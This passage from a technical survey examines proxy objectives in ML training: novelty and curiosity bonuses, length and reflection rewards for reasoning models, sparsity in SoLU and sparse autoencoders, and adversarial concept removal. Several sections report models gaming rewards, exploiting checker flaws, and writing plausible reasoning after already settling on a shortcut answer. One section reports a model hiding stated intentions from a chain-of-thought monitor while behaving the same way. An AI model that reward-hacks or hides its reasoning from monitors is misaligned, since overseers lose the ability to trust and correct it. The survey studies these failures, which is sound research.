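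Other researchers instead reward novelty only in correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) does so to avoid encouraging the model to fail in varied ways. But the model then earns no bonus on problems it always gets wrong, where exploration would help most. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also requires a correct answer, and measures surprise with a copy of the starting model whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot change the measure. But a trick that scores as surprising once will score that way every time, so the bonus no longer shrinks as the model repeats the trick. Comparing each answer with other correct answers to the same prompt limits this problem, since a trick they all use gives none of them an advantage.

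Recent work on open-ended problems has kept prediction error as the reward. *CURIO* (2026) predicts how a language model's internal activations change from one token to the next, and rewards errors in that prediction only at tokens outside the model's most likely choices. The weight of this bonus decreases over training. The method outperformed training with the task reward alone on several mathematical and denoising problems, and produced more varied code. The paper acknowledges that both prediction error and variety in code "remain proxies", and that further controls would be needed to show that the model really explores ideas.

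Agents that use computers face the situation closest to the original television. In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a model to operate a real desktop, where news pages and other content change by themselves. Its reward included the error of a model predicting the next screen, plus bonuses for changing the screen and for visiting screens that differed from one another. Training increased the diversity of the screens it visited, but they measured diversity as the average difference between screens, which is almost the same quantity they rewarded. An agent that kept refreshing a changing page could score well on both the reward and the diversity measure, so a held-out measure would have to be based on something else, such as how many different programs or functions the agent had used.

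*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error from random network distillation to penalize unfamiliarity instead of rewarding it. When a system generates several answers and picks the one that a reward model scores highest, that answer may be an unusual one that the model has scored too high. The method therefore subtracts a penalty based on the error from each score, which reduces reward hacking.

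## Rewarding long and reflective reasoning

Gao and colleagues' novelty bonus made a language model's answers longer as a side effect. Other developers have rewarded length on purpose, because they want models that work through a problem and check for errors before answering. A chain of thought is the text a model writes between reading a question and giving its final answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the model can build on a calculation it has already written. In a long chain of thought, it may also try several approaches, detect a mistake and go back.

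*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about its open-weight reasoning model of the same name, shows the appeal of long reasoning. The model solved 61.8 percent of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, writing fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens. Generating more text as separate answers, which cannot correct one another, did not close the gap. Taking the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers raised its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school contest, only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent with single answers.

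The goal is for the model to check and revise its reasoning in ways that improve the answer. The easiest proxies are the length of the text and how often words such as "wait" appear, but a model can increase both without checking anything.

### Paying for length

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model, then applied reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. When the only reward was 1 point for a correct answer, the reasoning grew until it no longer fitted in the model's 16,000-token window, and training accuracy collapsed.

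To control the length, they made the reward depend on it. For an answer of L tokens, with a maximum of L_max, their cosine reward is

reward = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end) (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

where r_start is the reward at length zero and r_end the reward at the maximum. For correct answers the reward fell from 2 to 1 as length increased, and for wrong answers it rose from −10 to 0. An answer that ran into the limit scored −10. The model was supposed to be brief when it knew the answer and to keep thinking when it did not. With their limit of 14,336 tokens, the rewards come out as follows:

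| Length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |

If the model has written 3,584 tokens on a question it cannot solve, tripling the length gains it 7.1 points, whatever the extra text contains. Solving the problem at that greater length would gain it only another 2.6 points.

The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable than the plain reward did, and it improved scores on test problems. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues also counted how often it wrote "alternatively," as a rough held-out measure of whether it was trying different approaches, and the count fell as training continued. The pressure to repeat was strongest when accuracy was low, because only wrong answers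 received a higher reward for being longer.

They then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the same answer. Lengthening a wrong answer adds at most about 0.001 per token, so exact repetition now reduced the total reward. Answers became shorter and test scores improved. In the best version, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached 58.0 percent, compared with 50.4 percent before reinforcement learning. But the penalty covers only exact repetition, so a model that reworded its earlier text would avoid it and still receive the reward for length.

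Another of their experiments suggests that rewarding a model for writing "alternatively" would work poorly. They discounted the reward for correctness by 0.99 per token, so a token 1,000 places before the end received less than a ten-thousandth of the credit. The model wrote "alternatively" more often, but it was abandoning approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9 percent, lower than before reinforcement learning.

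### Counting reflective words

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, had the opposite problem. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, that often kept checking long after it had found the answer. They added a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, reflective words became much rarer, with the average distance between them rising from 105 tokens to 814, and accuracy fell from 91.7 to 86.0 percent. On AIME 2024, the hardest of their five test sets, the distance rose only from 85 to 99 tokens, and accuracy did not fall. Their explanation is that on hard problems the model needed reflection to earn the reward for a correct answer.

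To protect reflection on easier problems, they added a reward based on the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". The density D is the number of these words divided by the number of tokens, with words close together counted once. The reward is

R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

where D₀.₂ is the density that separates the least reflective fifth of answers in the training data from the rest. It was one reflective word per 225 tokens. A 900-token answer with no such words therefore scores −1, one with two scores −0.5, and one with four scores 0. An answer with forty also scores 0.

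Deng and colleagues penalised only the lowest fifth to avoid encouraging the needless checking they were trying to reduce. Without the upper limit, the answer with forty reflective words would earn 9 points, compared with 1 for being correct. A model could earn those points by scattering "wait" and "but" through its text, just far enough apart to count separately, much as the Diplomacy model sent duplicate messages when each one earned a bonus. The experiments varied the threshold but always kept the limit. Penalising the lowest two fifths instead of one increased token use from 84 to 97 percent of the original model's and slightly lowered accuracy.

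Averaged over the five test sets, the main results were:

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Correctness | 81.2% | 102% |
| Correctness and brevity | 77.4% | 51% |
| Correctness, brevity and reflection | 82.1% | 72% |

In this table, only correct answers could earn the reward for brevity. The reflection reward also made answers longer, so the extra text may explain part of the gain. Two other methods shortened the same model's reasoning to 71 and 76 percent of the original tokens and reached 79.2 and 80.5 percent accuracy, respectively. This suggests that length is not the whole explanation, although those models also differed in their training data and methods.

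The word count probably worked here because the model already tended to use these words when it was checking something, and the reward only discouraged it from losing that tendency. A model without the tendency could satisfy the same reward by adding four of these words to every 900 tokens.

### Rewarding the answer instead

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, on mathematics, coding and logic problems, starting from a 671-billion-parameter base model, which had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer, which a program could check, and one for putting the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. Neither part rewarded length or reflection. The training was close to incentive shaping, since the problems were hard enough that careful reasoning was a good way to get them right.

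R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, and its reasoning grew steadily longer. DeepSeek tracked ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their total count rose to five to seven times its starting level. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about step 8,000.

Those counts can rise even if the proportion of reflective words does not, because longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, around the time "wait" became common. The rise in accuracy is much stronger evidence that the longer reasoning was useful.

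The main alternative was a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried one and gave three reasons for not using it. First, it is hard to define a single step. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, *DeepSeek-R1* states that using such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training process. The paper adds that these failures do not prove the approach cannot work.

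A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, supports a narrower version of this conclusion. Process reward models are often better than whole-answer reward models at choosing among finished answers or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where models may hack them severely, perhaps because there are too few step labels to make the scores reliable. Reinforcement learning trains a model on these scores, so the model can learn to produce whatever the process reward model mistakenly scores too high, whereas ranking answers leaves the model that wrote them unchanged.

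DeepSeek did directly reward one property of the reasoning text. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, so the training of R1 included a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent throughout training, with no loss in mathematics performance and a slight loss in coding. The reward measures almost exactly the intended property, which leaves little room for the model to earn it in some other way.

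### What the base model could already do

The growth of reflection in R1-Zero does not mean that reinforcement learning created it. Yeo and colleagues trained another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0 to 77.4 percent, but the reflective words they tracked did not become noticeably more common. The base model already wrote "recheck" before this training. During training, its answers shortened and then lengthened, but never exceeded their original length.

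They also searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used to train base models, for phrases typical of a sudden realisation. Many of the matches came from forum threads in which people proposed different approaches and corrected one another. They hypothesise that reinforcement learning mainly recombines skills that the model picked up from such text. DeepSeek's base model could also have learned such skills from its training data, which *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges contained many reasoning traces and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

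DeepSeek tested whether copied reasoning traces were necessary by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-following version. Copied traces therefore cannot explain all of the improvement, though the test measured accuracy rather than reflection.

The starting model still matters a great deal, because a reward for correct answers cannot reinforce useful checking that the model hardly ever does. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models tended to repeat themselves, much like the model trained on the cosine reward.

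### Whether written reflection does any work

A word like "wait" expresses reflection, but the developer wants the final answer to rely on actual checking. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested the connection by preventing two small reasoning models from producing about thirty words associated with reflection. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 38.7 to 41.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but fell from 91.2 to 89.5 percent on GSM8K. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 15.1 to 10.1 percent on AIME 2024. Both models could still use other words to check their work.

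Yu and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. Under that limit, the larger model scored 21.6 percent on AIME 2024 with no words banned, whereas DeepSeek measured 55.5 percent for the same model with a limit eight times as high. Many answers were probably cut off, so banning words that prolong the reasoning may have helped simply by letting the model finish. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) warns that suppressing all such words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy.

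A more direct test is to measure how much each written step changes the answer the model is likely to reach. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used this test to examine how models arrived at wrong answers. A model trained to reason at length was committed to its wrong answer from the start in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1 to 3 percent for models without that training. In 59 percent of cases it moved gradually towards the wrong answer, so the text usually had some influence. But when the prompt included a hint about the answer, most of the model's steps made no significant difference.

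Models can also find mistakes when asked. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) inserted one error into a chain of arithmetic or a worked solution to an equation and asked a 4-billion-parameter model for the earliest wrong step. The model picked the right step in a non-negligible share of cases. This shows that the model can check steps, but not that it does so whenever it writes "wait". *AhaPro* (2026) cites studies in which steps that looked like self-checking were sometimes only decorative. Reflective words are therefore an unreliable measure of checking, which can also happen without them.

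### Correct answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also earn a reward for correct answers in unintended ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, deliberately added flaws to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model. In one version, each mathematics question's index number was also its answer. In another, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5. The model learned to exploit both flaws and earned more reward than a model trained without them. When the researchers removed the index number or made it misleading, the model trained with it performed badly.

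Its reasoning still looked plausible. After each step, Zhang and colleagues measured how concentrated the model's predictions were on one final answer. In shortcut answers this concentration was typically high from early on, which suggests the model had already settled on an answer and was using the remaining text to justify it. A detector based on this measure achieved an F1 score of about 0.90 for each flaw, while GPT-4o, reading only the text, scored 0.62 and 0.60. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The experiments used small models and planted flaws, so they do not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

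Penalising suspicious reasoning may not prevent such behaviour. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for stating bad intentions in its chain of thought can stop stating them but continue to behave the same way. This is one argument for keeping monitoring tools out of training.

DeepSeek limited this kind of pressure when it trained R1 to be helpful. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the whole response. The helpfulness score was still unreliable. With longer training it kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

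## Penalising activity to make neurons readable

A chain of thought is written in words, but the activations behind it are lists of numbers, and reading them requires knowing what each number stands for. This would be easiest if each neuron stood for one concept, so that a neuron for French text was active only on French text. Researchers have found some neurons like this, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to what looks like a mixture of concepts. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

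Several attempts to make units more readable have limited their activity. The reasoning is that if only a few units can be active at once, each one should have to stand for something specific. The target behaviour is readability, and the proxy is sparsity, meaning few active units on any one input.

### Why concepts might share neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

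Two neurons can represent five concepts. Their activations define a point on a plane, and the five concepts are directions on that plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer measures how far the point lies along that concept's direction. When one concept is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 for that concept, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and negative for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. But when two concepts that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the reading is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the absent concept between them.

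Sharing neurons therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Many concepts rarely do, since most text has nothing to do with most subjects. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of directions nearly at right angles to each other, which keeps the errors small. But nobody can interpret either neuron in the example on its own, because each one helps to represent at least four concepts.

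If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons help a network perform well, so forcing each neuron to represent only one concept should make the network perform worse.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get readable neurons at Anthropic by changing the function that language models apply to their neurons. The usual function acts on each neuron separately. Theirs makes neurons compete:

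SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, giving by far the largest shares to the largest numbers. Multiplying each value by its share leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A concept therefore keeps its strength when it is concentrated in one neuron and loses most of it when spread over many. This is closer to incentive shaping than to direct optimisation, because the loss contains no extra penalty.

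The new function alone made models perform like ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm straight after the function. This normalisation step subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation.

To measure readability, some of the researchers read about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent.

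But LayerNorm also gave the network a way around the competition. Suppose a concept gives four of eight neurons a value of 1 and leaves the others at 0. SoLU shrinks the four values to 0.18. LayerNorm then turns them into 1 and the zeros into −1, the same values it would have produced without SoLU. This works only when no other neuron is strongly active, because a strong neuron would dominate the normalisation. The second weight in the two-weight example similarly undid the shrinking of the first.

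Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models did this. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". They sorted about a thousand of its activations and found that many more of the weak ones were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but the difference was large. They concluded that SoLU had made some concepts easier to read and may have hidden others in small activations, where they were even harder to find than before.

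They later became more pessimistic about their readability measure as well, because evaluators saw only a neuron's strongest activations. SoLU pushes whatever does not fit in the strong activations into the weak ones. The test is therefore good evidence that strong activations became more readable, but provides little evidence about the rest of what the neurons did.

### Sparse autoencoders and shrinkage

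A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network alone and trains a second, smaller network to translate its activations. An encoder turns the activations x from one layer into a much longer list f of numbers called latents, and a decoder uses the latents to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent has a direction in activation space, and the decoder sums the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values. If each concept in the original network has its own direction, the autoencoder should be able to represent each concept with its own latent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

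The standard loss combines the reconstruction error with an L1 penalty on activity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. They penalise the total size of the latents instead. The number of active latents is itself a proxy for readability. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability".

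The L1 penalty makes every latent too small. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 and a single latent, whose direction has length 1, represents it. If the latent takes the value f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value is 0.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The accurate value of 1 gives a loss of 0.20. The same calculation for a concept of strength 3 gives 2.9, and a concept of strength 0.1 or less disappears completely. (The length of the direction has to be fixed, because otherwise rescaling would defeat the penalty, as in the two-weight example.)

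Shrinkage lowers the penalty without making anything more readable. The problem is fairly mild, because the latent still responds to the right concept, though too weakly.

### Feature absorption

A more serious problem, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, arises when one concept implies another. In their example, one latent represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". Because "short" starts with S, a readable autoencoder would activate both latents whenever the word appears. But the autoencoder can achieve a lower loss by putting the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then responds to words that start with S, except "short".

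| Solution, on the word "short" | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction error | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

They also prove that partial absorption helps. Let δ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, let p₁₁ be the probability that both concepts are present, and let p₁₀ be the probability that only the general one is. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average activity is

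p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Every increase in δ lowers the average activity, so gradient descent can reach full absorption without the loss ever rising. In their first experiment with artificial data, the general concept was present 25 percent of the time and the specific one 5 percent, so full absorption lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25. In their proof, the merged direction can be longer than the others. If all directions must have length 1, the "short" latent has to take the value 1.41, which is still less than 2.

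The artificial data contained four concepts, and the autoencoder had four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the two independent concepts. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the first concept occurred without the second 5 percent of the time.

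Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then found the latent that best matched each probe. In one autoencoder, a latent for words starting with S achieved an F1 score of 0.81 but did not respond to "short". A second latent, which responded to variants of "short", was only about a fifth as aligned with the S probe as the main latent, but it was about five times as active on that word, so it contributed a similar amount.

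They then checked whether the language model relied on that contribution. When they switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less confident that the word started with S. When they removed the S direction from the latent beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect. The information was still in the activations and the model still used it, but the latent that appeared to represent it did not activate.

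Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out general latents that stay weakly active and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Their counting method also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

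These gaps are hard to notice because someone who looks at a latent's strongest activations sees only words that fit. They matter most when a developer wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, or as a reward in training.

### Changing the limit on activity

Two newer designs remove the cause of shrinkage, which is the penalty on the size of active latents. TopK keeps the K largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents.

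Both designs still favour absorption. Under TopK, representing "short" with one latent instead of two frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in artificial data with BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active latents over many inputs. They also found it in TopK autoencoders trained on a Llama model. They made most of their measurements on the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which use JumpReLU. However, the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) found less absorption in every newer design it tested than in the standard ReLU autoencoder.

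Bussmann and colleagues addressed the cause of absorption directly. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and has to reconstruct the activations several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖² + an auxiliary term

Here x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The Gemma 2 2B version used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

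Suppose the smallest group contains a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the general latent is active on "short", the small group captures one of the two directions and has an error of 1. If the latent has a gap there, the small group captures neither and has an error of 2. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2 on each reconstruction, the gap reduces the penalty by at most 0.4 across the small group and the full set, which is less than the error of 1 it adds. The small group's error therefore raises the loss of the alternative solution, as adding b² to the penalty does in the two-weight example. If two latents enter in the same group, a gap doesn't add this error, which may be why some absorption remains.

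The results with an average of 40 active latents were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Neither autoencoder used the first-letter labels in training, so absorption is a held-out measure here. But Bussmann and colleagues designed their method to reduce absorption, so the other tests are important. In one, a classifier learned to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender went together, and the researchers then removed the latents for gender. Matryoshka autoencoders separated profession from gender much better than the alternatives. They also held steady or improved on most measures as the number of latents grew, while other designs often got worse. Training took about 50 percent longer.

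Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents scored about the same on one common measure of readability, which tests how well GPT-4o-mini can predict from a written description when a latent will be active. The score barely changed even though absorption fell by nine tenths, so this measure is a poor way to check for gaps.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared autoencoders on artificial data in which the true concepts are known. Matryoshka autoencoders were best at finding these concepts, despite reconstructing activations poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction but did poorly at finding the concepts. The standard loss rewards good reconstruction at a given sparsity, so choosing an autoencoder by that measure would have meant picking one that was worse at finding the concepts.

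*SAEBench* found that Matryoshka training often lost its advantage with more than 200 active latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that a retrained Matryoshka autoencoder will not necessarily learn the same latents.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers trained autoencoders mainly because they believed that the network's own neurons were too mixed to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that this belief was mistaken. Cammarata helped find the circuit that researchers first presented as an example of superposition.

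The essay attributes the mixed neurons of InceptionV1 mostly to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict. Cammarata's new explanation for the neuron that responded to cats and cars is that it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in MIT Technology Review.

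For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be one concept that had spread to related concepts during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

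Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings.

A study from Anthropic the next month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports part of the argument with a different measure. It examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatic description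 of what activates the neuron did not mention that name. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it concerns what a neuron adds on a single occasion.

Concepts seemed to be hidden in the weak activations of SoLU models, but weak activations may matter less in a modern model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, but that some are truly polysemantic.

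A network can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. The researchers have not yet tested the 90 percent figure.

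If the neuron findings hold up, some of the effort to make neurons readable was unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents. The neurons may therefore already provide what the penalty was meant to produce, in which case absorption is a flaw introduced by the autoencoder. The SoLU result also becomes harder to interpret, because some of the 65 percent of ordinary neurons that failed the test may have been readable to someone with better tools or more than two minutes. However, the 2026 studies did not examine those models.

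Autoencoders could still be needed outside a network's neurons. In a language model, neurons read from and add to a running total called the residual stream, which contains no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Chanin and Bussmann both studied Gemma autoencoders that read the residual stream, so readable neurons would not directly replace those autoencoders. Earlier evidence was mixed even for neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found superposition in early layers, but also found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to one concept.

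The assumption that a concept is a direction, and its strength a distance along that direction, may also be wrong. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. An autoencoder would represent all four tasks as different strengths of the same concept.

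If neurons are readable without special training, developers don't have to optimise a proxy for readability. Cammarata warns against treating the share of clean neurons as something "to optimize directly", and a model trained to raise that share could respond as the SoLU models seem to have done, by moving the mixture to where the measure does not detect it. Neurons that were not trained to be readable are already useful for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by reading what activated them and what they contributed. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

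## Removing a concept from a network's representation

A developer may find that a network's activations encode a concept that should not affect its decisions, such as a job applicant's gender. Deleting gender from the input rarely helps, because other details of a résumé predict it. Many researchers have instead tried to remove the concept from the representation, reasoning that later layers cannot use information that never reaches them. The target behaviour is a decision that does not depend on gender, and the proxy is how badly a classifier predicts gender from the activations.

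### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains two classifiers on the same representation. An encoder turns an input x into a representation h(x), and a task classifier c uses it to predict the task label y. The adversary, adv, tries to predict the protected attribute z. The adversary's weights change to reduce its own loss, while the encoder and the task classifier train to reduce

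L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's objective improves whenever the adversary does worse. In practice, developers put a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −λ.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. The task was to predict whether the emojis they had deleted from a tweet were positive or negative. The protected attribute was the author's race, which an earlier project had estimated from location and wording. They trained on 166,000 tweets and balanced both labels, so guessing would be right half the time.

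Elazar and Goldberg found that adversarial training did not fully remove information about race from an encoder's representations. Without an adversary, a classifier could recover race with 64.5 percent accuracy, although the task did not call for it. When they added an adversary, its accuracy soon fell to about chance, as it would if the information were gone, and stayed there. It was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data. But a fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished encoder's representations of the same tweets, reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

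A likely reason for the gap is that the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, while the fresh classifier trains on a fixed one. The encoder can lower its loss by encoding race in any way the current adversary does not yet detect. Chance-level accuracy by the adversary therefore shows only that one classifier failed while the encoder was training against it.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network could not learn the task at all. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the information completely.

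They reported similar leaks from networks trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, but those results are weaker. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, found that the classifiers behind those results generalised poorly to new tweets and so had learned correlations specific to one sample. The result for emojis and race is better supported because the original paper tested it on unseen tweets. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models. The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but a separate classifier still recovered considerable information about the protected attributes.

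### Gender in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Researchers commonly measured a word's gender bias by how far its embedding lay along the direction from "she" to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) set that distance to zero for words whose definitions do not specify a gender, and Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings with a loss that had a similar effect.

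In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before treatment and clustered their treated embeddings into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5 percent of the time for the Bolukbasi method and 85.6 percent for the Zhao method. A classifier trained on some of the biased words predicted the bias of others with 88.9 and 96.5 percent accuracy, respectively. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They concluded that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

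### Erasing everything a linear classifier can read

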